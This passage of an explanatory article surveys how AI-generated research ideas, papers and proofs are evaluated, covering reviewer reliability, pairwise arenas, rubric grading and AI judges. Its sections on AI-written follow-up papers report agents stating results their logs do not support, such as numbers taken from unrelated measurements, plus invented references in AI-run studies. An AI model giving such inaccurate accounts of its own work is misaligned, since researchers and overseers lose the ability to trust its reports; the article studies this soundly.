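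The 56.1% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12 between the two halves' scores, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the second half's verdict is whether an idea scores above or below that half's median. The equivalent for a single NeurIPS reviewer was 0.26 to 0.29. But the top and bottom quarters contained only about 65 ideas, so luck could easily have moved the 56.1% by six percentage points in either direction. The reviewers may have been almost as consistent as those at NeurIPS, or no more consistent than chance.

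Although the reviewers were inconsistent, they produced a clear result about novelty because each group's average came from more than 100 reviews, which cancelled most of the individual variation. Individual novelty scores typically differed from the group's average by nearly two points, but the average was uncertain by only about 0.16. A difference of 0.8 between groups is therefore unlikely to be luck, though the same difference between two particular ideas would mean almost nothing.

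### Carrying out the ideas

A reliable average can still be wrong if reviewers share a bias. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the AI ideas really were better by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 19 by people and 24 by the AI. The researchers chose their topics but received an idea at random, so they couldn't select the promising ones. They could change experimental details, such as which dataset to use, but not the proposed method.

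Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Each project then got four or five reviews from a pool of 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from. They rated the human and AI ideas about equally well executed, based on the quality of the code and how faithfully it followed the proposal.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
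|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but the differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas' advantage disappeared, but only suggests that the human ideas were better.

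The reviewers' comments explain part of the drop. Before execution, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After execution, reviewers could see whether a method beat simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures of success, which they had almost entirely overlooked when they had only the proposal.

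Some of the AI ideas were also too ambitious. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized that change. Researchers made this kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ideas. Si and colleagues found that even without those six, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

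Luck may have made the drop look larger than it was. In the 2024 study, the two groups of AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that researchers later carried out had averaged 6.0. The human ideas they carried out had scored slightly below the human average. When scores are this noisy, unusually high or low ones tend to move toward the average when ideas are rated again. This could account for at most about 0.75 points of the 1.83-point difference between the human and AI changes in effectiveness, and it explains almost none of the difference in novelty.

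The fall in the AI ideas' novelty score is odd, because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. The later reviewers could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work for both the AI and human ideas. That rule probably doesn't explain the fall, because the human ideas' novelty score didn't change. Reviewers may have marked an idea down when they learned nothing from the results, since the scoring guide included whether an idea "brings fresh insights".

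Judging unexecuted ideas thus failed as a way to compare AI ideas with human ones. The AI ideas led by 0.8 points overall before execution, but the lead disappeared after the experiments were run. The scores also did little to predict how individual ideas would be rated after execution. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas the correlation was −0.32, so the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterward.

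These correlations come from a weak test. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.3. Both sets of scores were also noisy, so even perfectly valid judgments would not have correlated strongly. If the earlier reviewers were as inconsistent as the 56.1% figure suggests, and the later ones were like those at NeurIPS, two panels judging the same quality would correlate at only about 0.36. There is therefore no evidence that the scores help anyone choose between individual ideas, and only weak evidence that they are no help.

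The later scores are also expert opinions, though better informed because the reviewers had seen results. A good idea can still get a low score because its experiment was poorly designed. All the ideas were also about prompting, where a few months are enough for a fair trial. An idea that needs five years of laboratory work could be harder to judge in advance.

### Rating the same idea twice

Neither study measured whether reviewers would rate the same idea the same way twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University, in fields from biomedical engineering to sociology, to rate seven ideas and then, typically a few weeks later, another seven. Six ideas in each set came from an AI. The seventh was a control, taken from a recent paper by someone else in the researcher's field and rewritten in the same format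 as the AI ideas. The control was the same both times, and nobody had told the researchers that it would reappear.

The two overall ratings of the control had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, so about 41% of the variation was noise between occasions. A researcher's rating on the 0-to-10 scale would have to change by more than 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed, so a move from 4 to 8 could be inconsistency.

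The ICC rises to as much as 0.74 if outliers are left out, but the lower figure is safer because the rules for finding outliers pick the people whose ratings changed most, so removing them is bound to make the others look consistent. Removing a single participant gives an ICC of 0.67 and reduces the average change in the control's rating from 0.44 to 0.31 points, which implies that this researcher raised the rating by eight or nine points. That may have been a slip, but a reliability study should measure slips too.

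Researchers rated originality more consistently than clarity. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.60 for originality and 0.29 for clarity. This is surprising, since originality seems more a matter of opinion, but all the ideas had been through the same template, so they may have differed little in clarity.

An ICC of 0.59 is much higher than the correlation of roughly 0.12 between different reviewers in the 2024 study. The fields and scales differ, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement about ideas is stable and comes from reviewers' taste or habitual harshness rather than carelessness. The Duke study can't separate taste from harshness, or either from the quality of the ideas, because researchers in different fields rated different controls.

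### A gain that may have been drift

The control was mainly meant to test a common way of improving AI systems. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to imitate the researchers' ratings, then used it to choose AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the control's score rose by 0.44 points even though the control had not changed. Subtracting that rise leaves a change of −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

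The first version of the study, from November 2025, made a stronger claim. It excluded three of 60 participants for extreme inconsistency and reported that the control's rating had risen by 0.61 points, a change so large that chance would produce it only 0.5% of the time. The ICC was 0.72. The latest version, from March 2026, includes 63 participants and excludes nobody. The rise of 0.44 is no longer statistically significant, since chance would produce one at least that large about 12% of the time.

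The title's claim that judgment drifts is therefore less secure. Individual ratings do change, but it isn't clear that they rise on average. The correction is also uncertain, because it relies on a single control idea per person. The interval from −0.77 to 0.45 includes the original gain of 0.29, so the adjustment could still have worked. In a separate group of 24 researchers who rated the same seven ideas twice, ratings rose by only 0.13 points. Subtracting that would leave a gain of 0.16.

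The control was still worth including because it gave the only reason to doubt the 0.29. Several controls per person would have given a clearer answer, but they would have made the surveys longer and people more likely to recognise a repeated idea.

### Comparing ideas in pairs

Another way to deal with drift is to show reviewers two ideas side by side and ask which is better. A reviewer who has become more generous since last month will be more generous to both, so her preference needn't change. She also doesn't have to decide what separates a 5 from a 6. But a comparison doesn't measure whether either idea is good.

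Pairwise voting became popular for ranking chatbots. Researchers have also used it to compare AI answers about scientific literature, with over 19,000 votes on the platform *SciArena*. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to research ideas, collecting over 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers on 24 AI systems (14 models, and five research agents that each ran on two models).

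For each task, the systems received the titles and abstracts of the papers that a published paper had cited, and had to propose a new method. An expert in the area then compared two anonymous proposals on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. For each criterion, the expert could choose one proposal, call a tie, or reject both as bad. Experts judged overall quality by which idea they would be more willing to spend time and resources on.

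Chen and colleagues turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength *s*, and assumes that the probability of system *i* beating system *j* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

The published ratings use the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a system with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 came first with 1,294 points. The agent AI-Researcher, running on DeepSeek V3.2, came second with 1,277, and Claude 4.5 Opus came third with 1,221. The lowest-ranked system scored 675.

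### Two figures that don't fit together

Many comparisons had at least two expert judges. Chen and colleagues report that the experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. The agreement rate seems close to guessing, although the alpha seems respectable.

They can't both describe the same votes in the usual way. Alpha is corrected for chance, so it can exceed the plain percentage of agreement only if some disagreements count as minor, for example if a tie is placed halfway between a vote for one idea and a vote for the other. But experts called only about 11% of comparisons a tie and split the rest almost evenly between the left-hand and right-hand idea, so there are too few minor disagreements to explain the difference.

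| How to read the 56.8% | Agreement expected by chance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as half an agreement | 50% | about 0.14 |
| Only identical verdicts count | 41% | about 0.27 |
| Only identical verdicts count, and alpha treats a tie as halfway | 41% | at most 0.39 |

The simplest version of alpha would reach 0.61 only if experts gave identical verdicts about 77% of the time. The two published figures could both be right if ties were much more common in the comparisons that several experts judged. In the most favourable case, ties would still have to make up at least 18% of those votes, and no two experts could have called the same comparison a tie. It seems more likely that alpha was calculated from something less variable than single votes, such as each expert's average result for a system, or that one of the figures is a mistake.

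The 56.8% agreement figure probably counts only identical verdicts, rather than counting a tie as half an agreement. If ties counted as half, two experts voting independently at the odds implied by the ratings would agree on about 63% of randomly chosen pairs. Real experts should agree more often than that, because they can also see that one particular idea is better than another.

Alpha would then be between 0.27 and 0.39, close to the kappa of a third for the NeurIPS committees. Two experts who both picked a side would have picked the same one roughly 70% of the time, which is better than guessing but much less impressive than 0.61. The resemblance to the 56.1% in the 2024 study is a coincidence, because that figure excluded the middle half of the ideas and had a chance level of 50%.

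### Stable rankings from noisy votes

Although the experts often disagreed, the ranking barely depends on which of them voted. Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. When they left out one research area at a time instead, the correlation was 0.998.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose experts prefer system A's idea to system B's 60% of the time, which is about what GPT-5.1's lead over Claude 4.5 Opus implies. Two experts who judge the same pair will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so a single verdict is hardly better than a coin toss. But as with larger panels of resolvers, the majority becomes more predictable as independent votes accumulate:

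| Number of votes | Chance that the majority prefers the weaker system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |
| 501 | less than 0.001% |

Each system in Ideation Arena took part in more than 400 comparisons, and most systems were much further apart than A and B. One should therefore expect a stable ranking, even from experts who disagree about nearly half of the individual pairs.

That is enough for someone choosing an AI system to ask for ideas, because they will use it many times and care about its average. It is also enough to show that a research agent can improve on the model it runs on. AI-Researcher rated 177 points above DeepSeek V3.2 alone, so experts would prefer its ideas about 73% of the time. But it isn't enough to separate systems with similar ratings. GPT-5.1 leads AI-Researcher by 17 points, so it would be expected to win 52.5% of the time, and confirming a difference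 that small would take about 1,500 direct votes.

The ranking can show which system is usually better, but it doesn't help someone choose between two particular ideas, because each idea gets only a few votes and the second-best system will often have the better proposal. A funder could ask more experts about the same pair, but at half an hour each, 101 opinions would take about 50 hours, half the time researchers needed to carry out one of the ideas in the 2025 study. For experiments this short, trying the idea may be a better use of experts' time than rating it.

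More votes don't remove a bias that most experts share, either. When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. Adjusting for length produced a ranking of overall quality that correlated at 0.84 with the original. Removing half the experts had changed the ranking much less. The adjustment may overcorrect, because longer proposals often contain useful detail. The weakest systems tended to write something like an abstract, with no equations or experimental plan. But an AI can add detail with very little effort, and the detail may impress readers without improving the research.

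Novelty was especially hard to judge under the arena's rules, because experts could use only the supplied papers and their own knowledge. In the 2024 study, where reviewers could search, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea wasn't new. Experts in the arena would have missed any earlier work they didn't know, and collecting more votes from people with the same gaps in knowledge would not have helped.

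The ranking could also be stable and still favour the wrong systems. Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of expert preferences at the proposal stage. AI ideas scored higher than human ones at that stage in 2024, and that result was also statistically solid, but it did not hold up when people tried the ideas.

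## Expert ratings of complete AI-written papers

Reviewers of a complete paper can see the experiments' results, while people who rate research ideas have to guess them. The reviewers still have to trust that the experiments happened as described and judge whether the results are valuable.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can extend published research. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 resulting problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. In about half, the agent has to explore a question rather than beat a known score. In one, for example, it has to find out how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

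The scientists also said what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model expanded their answers into instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. One edit changed a requirement for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions to at least four of them.

Nine agents received the original papers, with code and data, and wrote 135 follow-ups without a time limit. A valid follow-up had to be honest, include all the required files and meet the scientist's standard, which meant passing every item in the rubrics. GPT-6 Astra, which also ran one of the nine agents, graded the follow-ups and found none valid. It failed 114 on honesty and found only one that was both honest and complete.

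Because papers must pass every item, these results may understate the quality of the research. The honesty rubric has about 18 items per paper, so an agent that passed each item 97% of the time would pass all of them only 58% of the time. Most papers also lacked required records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, which reflects poor record-keeping more than poor science. If passing 90% of the items were enough, 12 papers would have met the scientists' standard, including four by GPT-6 Astra.

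### Real numbers in the wrong place

"Honest" is also a misleading name for what the first rubric measures. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, analysed the verdicts and found that papers typically failed for describing work slightly different from what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. A different AI judge regraded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many of them as the first judge had.

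Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 results that the agent's files didn't support, but 47 of these appeared in the files as values for something else. For example, one paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

Even this kind of checking leaves some discretion. When two people labelled the same 48 numbers, their kappa was 0.75, which rose to 0.89 after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 numbers from an earlier batch, kappa with the original labels was 0.56, and every change made the verdict stricter.

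Lee and colleagues graded only AI follow-ups, so it is unclear how many human papers would pass the same test. Human papers contain errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of the psychology papers it examined.

### What the original authors objected to

To test the grading separately, Lee and colleagues gave each original author three of the AI follow-ups to their paper, in random order and without the agents' names. These authors said whether each follow-up had achieved its goal, what its major weaknesses were, and whether it was anywhere near the standard of their own paper. Lee and colleagues split the answers into 247 criticisms, then checked whether the rubrics covered each one and whether the AI judge agreed with it.

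| Question for the author | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Covered, and the AI judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 78% |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 75% | 48% |

The rubrics thus covered most of the weaknesses that authors raised as reviewers, but the AI judge agreed with only about half of their objections to scientific quality and impact. One author complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another said that a follow-up paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The AI judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it included all the comparisons with earlier work.

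The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the test counted only criticisms. A judge that found fault with everything would have scored 100%, and GPT-6 Astra did fail every paper. The authors had also helped write the rubrics, so the test partly measured whether they still agreed with their own criteria. That is closer to test-retest reliability than to agreement between judges.

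The three follow-ups that the authors judged came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They didn't judge any papers from the two agents that did best on the rubrics, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their criticisms may not apply to the strongest work. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty rubric on 11 of 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The author as judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied even more heavily on original authors. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and both authors recommended rejection.

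An original author has spent months on the question and knows which approaches fail and what would count as progress, while a conference reviewer may have a few hours and no experience with the problem. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them.

But original authors have a stake in the result. They have already chosen an approach and may prefer papers that follow it. They knew AI had written the papers. In both studies they also co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

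The rejections seem justified. The agents had their drafts assessed by the system's built-in AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors, although it usually rated the papers weak rejects. An outside AI tool that the agents also used recommended accepting early drafts. Both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

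Some of the criticism is also convincing without the author's authority, even to a reader with no stake in the question. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect when its predictions were becoming less accurate. When they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Bias would matter more for a good paper that took an unfamiliar approach. Both authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early attempts. They may have judged the ideas reasonable because they were good or because they were familiar. A better test would mix in an unpublished human paper on the same question and add a second expert with no stake in it. Lee and colleagues hid only which agent wrote each paper.

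Original authors are probably the best judges of whether an AI-written paper answers their question, but they are a worse choice for judging whether it is as good as their own paper, because they would have to rate their own work too.

### When experts agree less than chance

Outside experts avoid this conflict of interest, but they may not agree with each other. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to search for a set of genes that predicts which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The models produced 21 reports, 12 of them with access to a package of medical research skills. The reports were plans and analyses, not finished papers. The researchers work for the company behind the package.

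Two experts scored every report from 1 to 7 without knowing how the AI had produced it. Reports made with the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39. But the two experts' scores for the same report differed by 0.67 on average, and the intraclass correlation was −0.15.

An estimated ICC can be negative, even though the ICC is meant to be a share of the variation in scores. This is because the formula subtracts the disagreement between reviewers from the spread between papers' average scores. Suppose one expert gives two papers 6 and 5, and the other gives them 5 and 6. Both papers average 5.5, so the averages don't vary, although the experts disagree about each paper. The estimated ICC is then −1, the lowest possible value with two reviewers.

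In the lung cancer study, the variance between the reports' average scores was about three-quarters of what would be expected if the experts' scores were unrelated. Averaging two experts' scores normally improves reliability, but when the reliability estimate is already negative, the same calculation lowers it further, here to −0.36.

The negative ICC is more likely due to chance than to the experts wanting opposite things, such as one rewarding extra detail that the other found distracting. With only 21 reports, an estimate of −0.15 is compatible with a true ICC of almost 0.3, about the same as for a single NeurIPS reviewer. The reports may also have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank them reliably.

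A study can detect an effect that is smaller than the disagreement between raters, as the 2024 study of research ideas showed. The lung cancer study was too small to do so. Its 95% interval for the package's benefit runs from −0.04 to 0.90, and a study would need about 30 reports in each group to detect a true difference of 0.39 four times out of five.

### Pass or fail

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked experts for simpler verdicts on AI-run social science. In 100 runs, the AI worked alone from the research question to the finished paper. In another 100, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method and the decision to publish.

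Three experts gave each study a pass or fail on three points:

- Feasibility: whether the available data could answer the question.
- Identification: whether the method could credibly separate cause from correlation.
- Consistency: whether the text matched the results and the references were real.

Two votes out of three decided each point. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.67, twice as high as for the NeurIPS committees.

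Experts can agree more easily on a coarser scale, since two who would have scored a paper 5 and 6 can both pass it. But a coarser scale doesn't usually raise kappa. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.5 and each passes the half of the papers they scored higher, their kappa is only 0.33.

The high kappa probably comes more from the written criteria and the large differences between the studies, some of which relied on data that didn't exist. Mixing supervised and unsupervised runs also raised it. On feasibility, 83% of supervised runs passed, but only 37% of unsupervised runs did. Experts who voted at random at those rates within each group would have a kappa of about 0.2.

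The same scale might have been useless for the lung cancer reports. They averaged more than 5 out of 7, so experts would probably have passed nearly all of them, agreeing almost perfectly without showing which reports were better. A pass also doesn't show whether a study was excellent or barely acceptable, and a majority vote can overrule the one expert who looked up a reference and found it was invented.

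Splitting the verdict into three points added limited information because the failures overlapped heavily. Among the 100 unsupervised runs, 63 failed on feasibility, 69 on identification and 71 on consistency, but only 72 failed on any point, so at least 59 must have failed on all three. Some of this overlap is to be expected, since an impossible study can hardly have a credible method, but the experts may also have let one serious fault affect their other verdicts.

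Zhu and colleagues' main result is that supervision reduced failures from 72% to 16%. A flawed study didn't count as a failure if the person in charge refused to publish it, which is a sensible way to measure how much bad research gets out. But it exaggerates how much supervision improved the research itself, because at least 35% of the supervised runs had a serious flaw, counting only those that failed on identification. The experts may also have been able to tell from the refusals which runs were supervised, although the study was meant to be blind.

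### What one acceptance can show

Developers have also submitted AI-written papers to real conferences. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. In 2025, Sakana AI sent three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

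The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If Sakana's three papers had each had a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one being accepted would have been 97%. With a 20% chance each, it would still have been 49%. One acceptance in three therefore shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but gives little indication of how often it would do so.

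Sakana's researchers also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They argue that without this filtering the system would have written the same papers, along with others, at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI wrote an acceptable paper, but the success rate applies only to papers that people selected. Sakana's own reviewers also thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

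Selection is a bigger problem when developers don't disclose their failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI papers are cheap to produce, so a company can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Someone who submitted 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, would get at least one accepted 88% of the time. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions and used only one venue, which makes its result easier to interpret.

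Later in 2025, Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. The main proceedings have a higher standard than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) compares review scores for papers by several AI systems. Zochi's two papers averaged 4.50, while three by AI Scientist-v2 averaged 2.75, below the 3.30 average for ten papers by its predecessor. An acceptance is therefore a poor guide to which system is better. The report also concludes that review scores aren't enough, and that authors need to inspect AI-written papers themselves and report any fabrications.

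In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference required an AI to be the main author of every paper. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three AI reviewers assessed each of 253 complete submissions, and human experts reviewed only the 79 with the highest scores. The organisers accepted 48 of the 253 (19%). That is a lower rate than at the ICLR workshop, but AI scores determined which papers the experts reviewed, so an unusual paper that the AI reviewers undervalued had little chance of acceptance.

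Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable verdict, in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*. Ten experts rated five papers by the team's AI system and 15 published human papers, without knowing which were which. From these ratings and an AI reviewer's scores, Wu and colleagues conclude that the AI papers came close in quality to papers from MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference, and surpassed those from two other conferences. A separate conference devoted to AI scientists accepted one of the system's papers after peer review.

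All five papers were about a single task, so the system might do worse on others. Wu and colleagues' experts judged manuscripts, whereas Lee and colleagues' integrity check compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. Experts could rate an AI paper highly even if it would fail that check, because a number taken from the wrong experiment looks the same on the page as a correct one.

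## Rubrics and AI models as judges

Comparing a paper with its code and logs takes many small checks, more than most experts have time for. Evaluators therefore often write a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and have an AI model decide which ones the work meets.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics on a large scale to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent in the main test, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. That score is now out of date, but the grading method is still a good example of how a rubric works.

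Each paper's rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, which divides into the paper's main contributions. These divide again and again, until an expert could check each criterion in less than 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails only the criteria at the ends of the branches. The score at every higher level is a weighted average of the scores just below it, and the score at the top is the grade. Together the 20 rubrics have 8,316 criteria of three kinds:

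- 3,674 about whether the agent wrote the right code
- 4,076 about whether the code ran as required
- 566 about whether the results matched the paper's

Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one submission, while an AI judge running on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded one for about $66.

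To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of deserved passes that it gave. The researchers consider the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human, though less accurate than an expert.

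A judge's mistakes don't cancel out, even over hundreds of criteria per paper. Suppose a judge is wrong about 17% of the criteria an agent met and 17% of those it didn't. If all criteria have equal weight, an agent that met 20% of them would score about 30%, and one that met 40% would score about 43%. Adding more criteria would make these scores more stable but not more accurate.

### Who sets the weights

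Splitting a verdict into small criteria leaves less discretion at each step, but someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Suppose two agents try to reproduce the same paper. One writes good code that rarely gives the right results, while the other does half of everything. Which agent scores higher depends on how much the code and the results each count.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
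|---|---|---|
| Code criteria met | 80% | 50% |
| Running criteria met | 50% | 50% |
| Result criteria met | 10% | 50% |
| Grade with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Grade with weights of 30%, 20% and 50% | 39% | 50% |

The new weights reverse the ranking, even though every pass and fail stays the same. If running the code always counts for 20%, B wins whenever the results count for more than about 34%. Both sets of weights are defensible, the first for judging whether an AI can program and the second for judging whether it can replicate research.

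The shape of the tree also affects how much a criterion counts. One of four equally weighted criteria at the top level is worth 25% of the grade. If the rubric's author instead puts it one level down, as one of ten equally weighted criteria under a parent worth 25%, it is worth 2.5%.

The choice of weights can change scores considerably. A cheaper version of PaperBench leaves out the second and third kinds of criteria, in effect giving them zero weight, so nobody has to run the code. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43% on this version and 24% on the full one, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.48.

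Agreeing on the weights with one of a paper's authors is better than guessing them, but another author of the same paper might have chosen different weights. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". Evaluators could therefore publish a separate score for each kind of criterion and check whether their ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

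### Marking schemes for proofs

For proofs, a rubric can make an AI judge much more accurate. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, in which experts graded 435 AI proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale of 0 to 7. Each problem had its own marking scheme. One scheme gave one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three further steps, and capped the total at 5 if the last step was flawed. When two or more experts graded the same proof, they were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

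Ma and colleagues then tested six AI models as judges. Without help, all six were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With the marking scheme, their average error ranged from 0.4 points too low to 1.0 too high. OpenAI's o3 did best when it also had a reference solution, coming within a point of the experts' grade 76.5% of the time, up from 49.5% without help.

Some of this agreement comes from the schemes. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote them, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts could depart from a scheme when a proof took a new approach, but they and the AI judges started from the same one. If a scheme undervalued a difficult step, both might have done so too.

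A marking scheme also requires a known solution, which most research doesn't have. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges that received only the problem and the proof. Experts had annotated 888 AI-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate to doctoral level, separating fatal errors from those a minor correction would fix. First Proof's editors similarly distinguished major from minor revisions.

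The main score in this test, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of valid proofs that a judge accepts and the percentage of invalid proofs that it rejects. The score is low if either percentage is low, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. A stricter version gives credit only if the judge's reasons also match the experts'.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
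|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The best score for getting both the verdict and the reasons right was 65.1, and the main weakness was accepting invalid proofs. Correct rejections were also often poorly justified. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for the right reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were based on wrong or incomplete reasons.

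GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example about a step that mathematicians conventionally leave out. These disagreements are more about how much detail a proof needs than whether it works, so instructions about the expected level of detail might prevent many of them.

GPT-5.5's acceptance of a proof is weaker evidence that the proof is valid when valid proofs are rare, just as a yes verdict is weaker evidence when the event is unlikely. If half of the proofs are valid, about 75% of those that GPT-5.5 accepts will be valid. If only a tenth are valid, the figure falls to 25%.

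These results probably understate what AI judges can do today. Kong and colleagues chose proofs because another AI judge had graded them inconsistently, so the proofs were harder to assess than ordinary ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also no longer the strongest models.

### Asking the same judge again

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge on about 2,000 expert annotations. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight times. On 94 proofs held out from training, its verdicts had a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

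Most of that lead came from the training. With a single reading, the judge already scored 79.1, accepting 81.4% of valid proofs and rejecting 77.0% of invalid ones. With eight readings, it accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones. If the readings had been independent, all eight would have accepted a typical valid proof only about 19% of the time (0.814⁸). The eight readings evidently tended to agree, which is why the rule rejected so few additional valid proofs and still accepted 15% of the invalid ones.

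*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a newer test on research-level theorems in computer science, has GPT-5.5 vote three times on each proof and accepts the proof if at least two votes are in favour. A majority rule rejects fewer correct proofs than a unanimous one but accepts more incorrect ones. Before the vote, a separate step compares the theorems that a proof cites with their original sources, which should catch the kind of invented citation that ruined several answers in First Proof. Experts also audit selected proofs.

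### Novelty according to AI

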